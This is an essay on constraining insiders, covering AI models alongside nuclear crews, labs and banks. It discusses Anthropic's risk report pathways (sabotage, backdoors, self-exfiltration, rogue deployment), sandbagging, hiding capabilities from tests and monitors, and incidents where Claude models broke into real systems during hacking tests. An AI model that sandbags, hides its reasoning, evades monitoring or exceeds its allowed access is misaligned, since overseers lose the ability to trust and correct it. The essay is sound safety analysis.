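An organisation that constrains an actor does not have to predict what the actor wants, but it still has to predict which acts are dangerous, because it cannot block an act that nobody has thought of. It also has to predict what the actor can do within the constraints. If either prediction is wrong, an intent-independent claim can fail even though the organisation assumed the worst about the actor's motives.

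### Listing the dangerous acts

Gaps in a list of what an actor can do matter far more if the actor is hostile than if it is careless. Suppose an AI agent could wreck a company's records in 20 ways and the company has blocked 19 of them. This prevents 95% of the damage if the agent only makes mistakes and makes all 20 equally often, but none of it if the agent wants to wreck the records and can find the twentieth way. The rules on reinforced cockpit doors had one such gap, because they did not prevent a pilot from locking out his own captain.

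Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed lists of this kind for AI. It focuses on the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and it names eight pathways. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant back doors in code, or corrupt training data, to help later models. It could copy itself out of the company or run without permission inside it. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. The company's February report listed the same eight.

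Anthropic claims that this list is sufficient. Zvi finds it useful but rejects the inference that ruling out eight pathways rules out everything else. A company has usually prepared for the dangers it lists, so it is likely to be better defended against them than against unexpected ones. He would give the result more weight if the company had not considered the eight dangers when it built its safeguards. He also objects that the list concerns intentional harm. In his view, the failures at OpenAI that led to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face mostly did damage as a by-product of models pursuing other goals.

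An organisation can roughly estimate how many dangerous acts its list omits by having two teams write lists separately. If one team finds 20 acts, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, then the second team found 60% of what the first team found. If it also found 60% of all the dangerous acts, the total is 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25. The teams have 23 between them, so about two are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same acts, which people with the same training often do, so it is better to treat it as a minimum.

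### Insiders who study the safeguards

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked in counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He used his legitimate access to the bureau's computerised case records to search for his own name, his home address and places where he left documents for his handlers. If the FBI had opened a case on him and recorded it there, he could have found out before anyone questioned him. His ability to avoid capture came partly from the access the FBI had given him for his job.

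Insiders learn what the safeguards are in the course of their work, without having to investigate them as an outsider would. Staff at the Russian nuclear institute knew that the American radiation monitor was off on Thursdays because they walked through it every week. Designers therefore have to assume that insiders know how every safeguard works, except for the few things that can be kept secret, such as a key. The FBI could have kept its spy investigations in a system that most of its agents could not search, which would have worked against Hanssen even if no one suspected him.

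AI models may learn about safeguards from documents. Anthropic's report has an appendix describing how the company monitors its models in internal use. Publishing it helps outsiders find flaws, but if later models are trained on text like this, they could start work with the kind of information Hanssen had to look up.

### Mistakes about access

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking tests of hacking skill built by an outside partner, and were told in the instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The designers were right that hacking was dangerous and intended to make it impossible to hack real systems, but the mistake left the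 models able to do so.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs, and disclosed them in July. That search missed some runs. In August the company found the fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic says the models never tried to conceal what they had done. It considers their behaviour misaligned but narrow because they kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given. The lack of concealment is reassuring about the models, but it makes the oversight more worrying, because nobody noticed a break-in for about seven months even though the model had made no effort to hide it. Zvi asks whether the company can be sure it would notice something worse. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic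 raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Misalignment, in Anthropic's definition, covers reasoning inside a model that could influence its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The company separates the kinds it knows about from those it doesn't. It then divides the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear in so few that testers could miss it. For each kind:

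risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic makes a different argument for each.

| Kind of misalignment | Why it should do little harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

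In the last row, most of the reassurance comes from a forecast of motive. If "very unlikely" means 1%, "somewhat likely" means 60%, and a model with this kind of misalignment would certainly attempt a catastrophe, the risk is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%. An intent-independent claim would have to assume that the misalignment exists, and the risk would be 40%. These numbers are only illustrations, but any reasonable reading of the two phrases gives a similar contrast. Zvi doubts even the "somewhat likely". He argues that if misalignment were pervasive and nobody had noticed, the company would be so wrong about its models that it could hardly expect its safeguards to work.

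Anthropic gives several reasons to think pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Its earlier models did not show it, its experiments with deliberately bad training suggest that it would not arise by accident, and its tests of the current models did not find it. This is evidence only if the company would have noticed the misalignment. The argument therefore depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. According to Zvi, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

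How much a passed test lowers the chance of misalignment depends on how well the model can hide it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that a well-behaved model always passes the tests. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If the model is good at hiding and the tests catch only 10%, a pass lowers it only to 4.5%. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same point about safety arguments in general, saying that tests for bad motives are reliable only if the model lacks the ability to evade them.

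Anthropic supports its claim about covert capabilities with tests in which its models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. Zvi is sceptical of some of the evidence but thinks the claim is probably true for now, and he expects it to become less true. Anthropic acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

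The argument about safeguards also depends on what the model is able to do. For reversible harms, Anthropic reasons that a model would have to make many attempts, many of which would be monitored, and that the company would catch at least one and respond. If each of 20 attempts has an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one is 98.8%. A single attempt would have an 80% chance of going unnoticed. In a pilot report the year before, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that its evidence was less reassuring about harm from one-off actions than about plans that need long, reliable work and repeated evasion. The 98.8% figure also assumes that the model cannot tell which attempts are likely to go undetected. If it could, the attempts would not be independent, and 20% would be the wrong figure for any of them.

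### What outside reviewers found

In its assessment of February and March 2026, the independent evaluator METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on what the agents were unable to do, and METR expected that to change substantially within months.

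The companies had given METR unusual access, but on terms that limited its independence. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict in METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a more serious criticism than disagreement about the rating would have been, because a low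 rating is weak evidence of low risk if the methods could miss a higher one.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

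If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, Anthropic's safety depends on how well people can measure and predict ability.

### Whether ability is easier to predict than intent

Evaluators can test an actor's ability directly, but they can't quickly verify its loyalty. The MirrorCode benchmark, for example, tests whether AI agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR (2026) reports that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Completing such a task shows that an agent has the ability, whatever its motives.

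Designers can also add a safety margin. Suppose a company's agents fail at any break-in that would take an expert more than four hours. The company can keep them inside a system that would take an expert 40 hours to break, which allows for some measurement error. With human staff, a margin like this can last for years, because few clerks learn to hack at an expert level.

A failed test is harder to interpret, because the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call "sandbagging". An actor that wants fewer restrictions has a reason to do this. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi describes how Anthropic looked for sandbagging in a model it released in February 2026. Another model reviewed a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. If the reviewer found none, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of all the transcripts contained sandbagging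 it could recognise, but would put no limit on how many contained sandbagging it could not.

Zvi reports that Anthropic thinks a model might sometimes sandbag without mentioning it in its written reasoning, but is unlikely to sandbag and never mention it. He thinks this may be true for now but would stop being true just when it mattered most. Comparing a model's results in different settings helps somewhat. When one model scored lower than its predecessor on parts of a sabotage test, Zvi judged that it was almost certainly not sandbagging, because it scored highly elsewhere.

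Sandbagging can make the argument circular. A developer may believe that a model has no harmful aims because it lacks the ability to hide them, and that it lacks this ability because it fails the relevant tests. But a model with harmful aims would have a reason to fail those tests. To avoid this circularity, the developer needs either evidence from tasks on which the model has a strong reason to try, or a limit that holds even if the model is much more capable than it appears.

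Tests also saturate, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish a good model from a better one. A saturated test shows that a model has at least a certain ability but doesn't set the upper limit that a worst-case claim needs. By February 2026 most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company therefore based its judgement of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had agreed, a random sample of that size has a 5% chance of missing an opinion held by one employee in six. A blog post on the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less conviction, again because its best tests had saturated.

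What the actor can do is also changing quickly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because the models were helping. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

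Other evidence points to slower growth. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He writes that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success inside the company grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted.

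Someone designing a constraint has to plan for the high end of the range, even if Naam is right about typical work. Overestimating a model's ability wastes money on unnecessary safeguards, but underestimating it can remove the protection altogether. A margin that would have lasted 12 months at the earlier pace lasts about nine if progress is 1.3 times as fast, six if twice as fast and four if three times as fast. A break-in is also more like a benchmark than most office work is, because it has a clear goal and the agent can tell when it has succeeded.

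Ability is still easier to predict than intent for human employees, and for AI models that are far too weak to cause a catastrophe. A weak model would struggle to fake its failures consistently over thousands of tests and a lot of ordinary work. But this difference in predictability shrinks as models improve, because a model capable enough to be dangerous is also better at hiding what it can do. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months.

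This is a reason to prefer constraints that depend little on the actor's ability, such as secret sharing. By contrast, a reviewer who checks an agent's code for sabotage gives less protection as agents become more capable.

### When a constraint should expire

An organisation that approves a constraint has judged it strong enough for a particular actor with particular access. Once the actor becomes more able, that judgement is based on an outdated measurement. People seldom notice, because the constraint looks the same and nothing has gone wrong yet. The approval therefore needs an expiry condition, which is a result specified in advance that ends the approval unless someone shows that the constraint still works.

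The threshold has to be well below the level at which the constraint would fail, because ability keeps growing while people test, deliberate and build something better. If ability doubles at a steady rate:

expiry threshold = danger level ÷ (2^(delay ÷ doubling time) × possible understatement)

Suppose a containment system would fail against an agent capable of a break-in that takes an expert 64 hours. The company tests its agents every two months and needs another two months to replace the system, so the delay is four months. Ability doubles every four months, and the tests might understate it by a factor of two because the agent is sandbagging or the testers failed to draw out its full ability. The system's approval should then expire when an agent succeeds in testing at tasks that take an expert 64 ÷ (2 × 2) = 16 hours. If ability doubles every two months, the threshold falls to eight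 hours. If the company waited until its agents reached 60 hours, it would almost guarantee a period with no effective containment.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 included a simple condition for when its argument would still apply to a later model. Opus 4.1 met the condition, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so they needed a new argument.

A threshold is less useful if people can't agree on whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's August report treated its models as below the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold since its previous report. Zvi finds the new wording harder to parse but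 acceptable. He worries more about the general habit of revising thresholds, because a developer under pressure to release a model can always find a reason why the threshold should not count this time. Someone who does not gain from the release should decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, using a test chosen beforehand.

An organisation should tie expiry to events as well as review dates. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a developer can train a new model and start using it internally between two reports.

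| Event | Why the approval should lapse |
|---|---|
| A model reaches the agreed level of ability | The margin is nearly gone |
| A model gets close to the top score on the test | The test no longer gives an upper limit |
| The model gets a new tool or connection | Its access has changed |
| Someone finds that a safeguard was not working | The approval assumed that it was |

The same events matter for people, for example when a bank clerk transfers to the department that maintains the payment system.

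Following the principle of fail-safe defaults, the agent should lose its access when its approval expires and regain it only when someone renews the approval. The company then loses useful work during any delay, which gives its managers a reason to run the tests early. If the agent instead kept its access until a committee decided to remove it, every delay would extend an arrangement that nobody has shown to be safe.

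## Deciding whom to admit, whom to leave unchecked and when to relax

However well an organisation constrains people, it still has to decide who gets access and whom it can safely check less. Both decisions usually involve judging character, the kind of forecast that constraints were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Screening the people in a two-person team

The US military has some of the strictest two-person rules in the world, and it also screens the people who work under them. Department of Defense policy is that "Only those persons who demonstrate reliability will be certified" for specified nuclear weapons duties. In 2013 the US Air Force listed certification under the Personnel Reliability Program as the first requirement for a member of a two-person team, ahead of knowing the task's safety rules. Its current regulation also requires both partners to have passed reliability screening.

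The programme's manual is the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5210.42* (2015, amended 2022). ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists the manual's criteria. People must be dependable, alert, technically proficient and able to work in an emergency. They must also have "emotional stability, personal integrity, sound judgment, and allegiance to the United States" and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty.

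An examiner can test technical proficiency in an afternoon. Such testing helps the two-person rule regardless of anyone's intentions, because a partner who doesn't understand the work can't notice sabotage. Certifying allegiance, by contrast, means predicting what someone will want to do.

The military needs that prediction because a two-person rule fails if both partners are disloyal. Suppose each partner has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to commit sabotage, and screening halves that chance. If the partners' loyalties are independent, screening reduces the chance that both are willing to a quarter of what it was. But if 10% of betrayals have a cause that affects both partners, screening only reduces that chance by about half, from one in 9,900 to one in 19,900, which is the same proportion as for a single guard.

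An organisation can also admit fewer people, which lowers the chance that one of them is a traitor without requiring it to judge anyone's character. But a small staff may not have enough qualified people to fill every pair.

### The debate over laboratories after the anthrax letters

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a longtime employee of the US Army's infectious disease laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors charged him. The government then asked its biosecurity advisers how to make sure that people with access to the most dangerous pathogens were reliable.

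These people already had to pass a Security Risk Assessment, in which the FBI checks applicants against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. According to *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report on laboratory security, the government had rejected 192 of 31,349 applicants, or 0.6%. These figures are not enough to tell whether the check was too lenient or laboratories were already turning away unsuitable people. Of the 58 who appealed, 22 succeeded. Appeals could correct only factual errors, but the report recommended also considering the circumstances of an old offence.

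Some officials wanted to add the kind of screening that nuclear workers undergo. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), by the government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recommended against requiring this nationally. The board listed the traits it wanted in staff, such as emotional stability and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, and looked for ways to measure them. It found that psychological tests could detect major mental illness, but that identifying someone with malevolent intent seemed "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". Credit checks were no better, because a graduate student's debts do little to predict whether the student would sell a pathogen.

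The National Academies' committee reached a similar conclusion about integrity and personality tests. Integrity tests, which ask about honesty and past conduct, predict theft and other ordinary misconduct at work, but the committee knew of no research linking their results to betrayals of national security. Personality tests can identify mental disorders, but most research on terrorists has found no more mental illness among them than among other people. Both kinds of test also face the base-rate problem.

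Motives change over time, too. The committee cites an analysis of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007, divided into three periods. Money was the only motive for 74% of the spies in the middle period but for only 7% of those since 1990, when divided loyalties became the most common sole motive. A test based on the earlier cases would have looked for debt as it was becoming less relevant. The figures for the last period come from very few people, and the 7% was a single spy.

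NSABB also feared that heavy screening would drive talented young scientists into other fields and push research abroad. It thought isolating the remaining researchers might increase the insider threat. It had not measured any of these effects. The board acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on what the anthrax investigation had found about personnel reliability, so it lacked the details of the case that had prompted its work.

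The advisers were not enthusiastic about a two-person rule either. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) found that people used the term "two-person rule" for several different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| One person works and another only watches | Costs the most, and theft may be too subtle to see |
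| Two people do separate work in the same room | Neither is paying close attention to the other |
| One person works and another assists | Many experiments don't need an assistant |
| One person works while another keeps in contact from outside | Mainly allows a rescue |

The version in the first row comes from nuclear weapons work and works poorly for microbes. A scientist can take an invisible amount from a vial and grow more elsewhere, so even a careful observer might miss the theft. Counting vials wouldn't reveal it either, because the number stays the same.

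*Potential impact of a 2-person security rule* (LeDuc, Anderson, Bloom and colleagues, 2009) argued that an observer could also make the work less safe. The person working might hurry to avoid keeping the observer waiting, and the observer would be in a dangerous room for no scientific reason. The argument came from directors of high-containment laboratories, who would have had to find and pay for the observers, and it was not based on accident data. But hurrying is a plausible cause of accidents, and an accident with a deadly virus could also harm people outside the laboratory.

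The National Research Council's committee recommended that, where a risk assessment shows a need, anyone working in the laboratory should be in contact with a second person who can arrange a rescue. It considered this a safety measure, and for security it preferred to control who could enter the laboratory and record when they did. In a later report, NSABB advised the government not to mandate two-person rules or cameras, but to let each laboratory decide after assessing its own risks. It also recommended against psychological tests and polygraphs.

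The third premise of the case for constraints fails here, because a laboratory cannot make it impossible for a scientist who handles the pathogen to steal it. Entry controls limit how many people have the opportunity, but those people can still misuse it, so a laboratory depends more on trust than a missile crew does. Both groups of advisers therefore relied heavily on what they called a culture of responsibility, in which colleagues report worrying behaviour and managers know their staff.

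One of NSABB's later proposals would make that dependence somewhat safer by letting laboratory staff step back temporarily from dangerous work because of illness, grief or lack of sleep, without a penalty and without having to tell a supervisor why. The Germanwings co-pilot had strong financial reasons to hide his illness. Staff will use a scheme like this only if they believe it won't harm their careers.

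### Who watches the watchers

The people who enforce a constraint need access of their own. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. They also quote a senior Russian nuclear security manager who called guards "the most dangerous internal adversaries".

The 41% figure doesn't show that guards are less honest than other staff, because that depends on what share of the staff were guards. Guards were about six times as likely to steal as their colleagues if they made up 10% of the staff, but less likely if they made up half. Either way, watching everyone except the guards would have left a large share of these thefts unwatched.

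If a site hires supervisors to watch its guards, someone then has to watch the supervisors. Each new layer costs money and gives more people access, and the top layer is always unwatched. Organisations have three main ways to end this regress.

In **mutual checking**, two guards watch each other, so neither is at the top of the chain. This takes few resources, and it can stop an act in time because both guards are present. It fails if they collude, or if both gain from the same wrongdoing.

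Outside inspectors have a different employer and less reason to hide failures. The Pentagon's audit of the National Security Agency is an example. But inspectors usually arrive after the event, know less than insiders, and depend on the organisation to let them in.

**Publicity** lets anyone check, so the public does not have to rely on any one watcher's honesty. Cryptographers publish their methods for this reason. But a nuclear site can't publish its guards' schedule, and readers can discover a failure only after it has happened.

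These methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. An inspector who reports only to the organisation's managers is one more person to oversee, but publishing the evidence behind a finding lets other people check the inspector.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

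This arrangement should help with the inspectors' lack of knowledge. METR reviewed the August risk report using only what Anthropic had written, but staff inside the company can look for evidence themselves. The six staff are also insiders, so Anthropic had to decide whether to admit each of them.

The comparison with bank examiners is limited because they act for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. In its account of the early-2026 pilot with four companies, METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with them. This affected which redactions it challenged, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer or regulator might have found those the most useful part. A reader of the account commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more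 than the company needs the evaluation.

Some redactions are necessary, since a report on weak security could help thieves. But outsiders can't tell whether a passage was removed to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment. For example, redactions removed most of the best evidence from METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by stating whether the missing material would change the conclusions. METR stated at the top of its pilot report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement about the redactions rather than the companies', which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring verdict than a company selling the model does. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgement.

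### Why the president decides alone

Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, but the president can order the launch alone, without the consent of Congress, the secretary of defence or any general. Officers check that the order really came from the president, and the crews' two-person rule makes it hard for anyone to launch without such an order. Neither step tests whether the order is wise. Officers should refuse an illegal order, but they might have only minutes to decide whether it is illegal. No reliability programme covers the president, who is chosen by election.

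The arrangement began in August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, when President Harry Truman ordered the military not to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. The order moved the decision from generals to an elected civilian.

The main argument for letting the president decide alone is speed. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine much less. A second decision-maker might be asleep, out of contact or dead. If each of two people has a 95% chance of being available in time, requiring both raises the chance of failure from 5% to almost 10%. An enemy might also hope to prevent retaliation by killing either of them. Defenders of the current system, who give more weight to the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, add that it leaves no doubt about who is in command or who is responsible.

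The main argument against it is that the formal system does not protect against a president who is irrational, drunk or malicious. In Richard Nixon's last days in office in 1974, his secretary of defence, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check any unusual order with him first. He had no legal authority to add that step. If the account is accurate, the safeguard depended on his view of the president's state of mind and on officers' willingness to comply.

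Speed matters much less if the United States strikes first, because the president then chooses the moment. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed forbidding a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war. The political scientist Richard Betts and the legal scholar Matthew Waxman suggested a smaller change, which would require the secretary of defence to confirm that a first-use order was valid and the attorney general to confirm that it was legal. Opponents reply that such limits would weaken America's promise to defend its allies, and that a president might need to strike quickly if an enemy was about to launch.

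Choosing the second person is also difficult. The president can dismiss the secretary of defence and the attorney general, so neither is entirely free to refuse. Members of Congress are free to refuse, but they are slower and less able to keep a secret. Requiring the consent of even a secretary who could be dismissed would still cause some delay and force the president to persuade at least one other person. The case for this requirement is therefore strong for a first strike and weak for retaliation under attack.

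### What a clean record shows

Organisations often have to relax their constraints. In an emergency, there may be no time to find a partner. At other times there are too few reviewers, and with AI the shortage can grow so quickly that a company relaxes its oversight without anyone deciding to. If a company can check 20% of its AI agents' actions, and those actions double every six months while it hires no more reviewers, it can check only 5% a year later.

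Managers who have to check someone less often choose people with clean records. But a clean record under a strong constraint is weak evidence of how someone would behave without it. Suppose 1% of a bank's officers would steal if they could. If a second officer would stop every theft and everyone knows it, the dishonest officers don't try, and they have the same clean records as everyone else. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives:

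chance that an officer with a clean record is dishonest = (s × r) ÷ [(s × r) + (1 − s)]

Here s is the share of officers who are dishonest, and r is the chance that a dishonest officer would have a clean record.

| Evidence about the officer | r | Chance of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clean years when theft looked impossible | 100% | 1% |
| Ten clean years when a dishonest officer had a 5% chance of exposure each year | 60% | 0.6% |
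| Five secret tests passed, each of which would expose half of dishonest officers | 3% | 0.03% |

Long service gives less protection than managers may expect. Bunn and Sagan describe Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility in 1992 after working there for many years. The head of security for Ahmed Wali Karzai, a powerful Afghan official, had worked with the family for seven years when he killed Karzai in 2011. These cases show that betrayal can follow years of good conduct, though not that experienced staff are more dangerous than new ones. A person's loyalties may also change after the organisation has relaxed its checks.

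Better evidence comes from situations where an actor believes it could misbehave without being caught. For example, a bank could make a payment appear to need no second approval while secretly holding the money. Such tests are hard to do well. The last row of the table assumes that the five tests are independent, but a cautious thief might not steal in any of them. Someone who ignores a chance to steal $500 might still take $5 million. Staff who discover the tests may also resent them.

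AI developers can run the same test on thousands of copies of a model. If 3,000 copies behave well, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% would misbehave in that situation. But if the model recognises the test, or would misbehave only when given a more valuable opportunity, all 3,000 results are misleading for the same reason.

Accidental failures of a constraint can also be informative. The Anthropic models that broke into real systems during hacking tests could have done worse, and they kept to their exercise. But their instructions had described a simulation, so this doesn't show what they would do if they knew the systems were real and believed nobody was watching.

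An organisation can relax its checks gradually, so that a mistaken judgement does less harm. The bank might let an officer pay out $5,000 alone, and later $20,000, and review every payment afterwards. A patient thief would behave well until the limit reached its highest level, so the bank should never raise the limit above what it could afford to lose to a dishonest officer, however good the officer's record.

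The organisation can decide in advance which powers it will release in an emergency, and for how long. The U.S. Air Force rule that war exercises don't count as emergencies is useful because it stops people from treating routine pressure as an exception. Someone other than the person who wants the extra power should confirm the emergency where time allows, and the normal rule should return automatically.

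### Choosing whom to check at random

A bank that can't check every payment can choose some at random. Suppose it makes 100,000 payments a year and has time to check 5,000. It could check the 1,000 largest and pick another 4,000 at random from the remaining 99,000, giving each smaller payment about a 4% chance of being checked. A thief who makes 50 small fraudulent payments then has an 87% chance of having at least one of them checked.

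Random selection also leaves nobody exempt. If managers stop checking the people they trust most, anyone who knows who those people are knows whom to bribe or threaten. In the Brink's-Mat robbery, according to Pedersen, the insider told the robbers which two guards held the keys and parts of the combination to the vault. Random checks, like universal rules, also avoid singling anyone out.

Random checks also provide better evidence. If managers check only suspicious payments, they learn little about the rest. If the bank finds nothing wrong in 4,000 random checks, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.075% of its smaller payments are fraudulent, or about 74 a year. This assumes that reviewers recognise fraud when they see it. The estimate also describes behaviour when people know they face a 4% chance of a check, so it may not hold if the checks stop.

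The bank can also choose partners at random, but the timing of the draw matters. Suppose a dishonest officer has one accomplice among 19 possible partners. If the officer learns the partner's name before submitting a fraudulent payment, he or she can wait until the accomplice is drawn. If the bank draws the name afterwards, the payment has only a one in 19 chance of reaching the accomplice, and otherwise it goes to someone who may stop it.

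Random checks give little protection against a single disastrous act. A 4% chance of a check leaves a 96% chance that nobody looks, so acts that could cause a catastrophe need a check every time. For lesser acts, random checks work partly by deterrence, which depends on the actor fearing discovery. If the organisation has a valid warning sign, checks guided by it would catch more offenders than random ones. The organisation can use such a sign to add checks, as long as everyone else still faces some chance of being checked.

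Someone also has to run the draw, and that person could protect a friend. The bank can prevent this by publishing its selection method in advance and fixing the list of payments before the draw. It can then use public lottery numbers to choose which payments to check. An auditor with the list can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody altered the selection.
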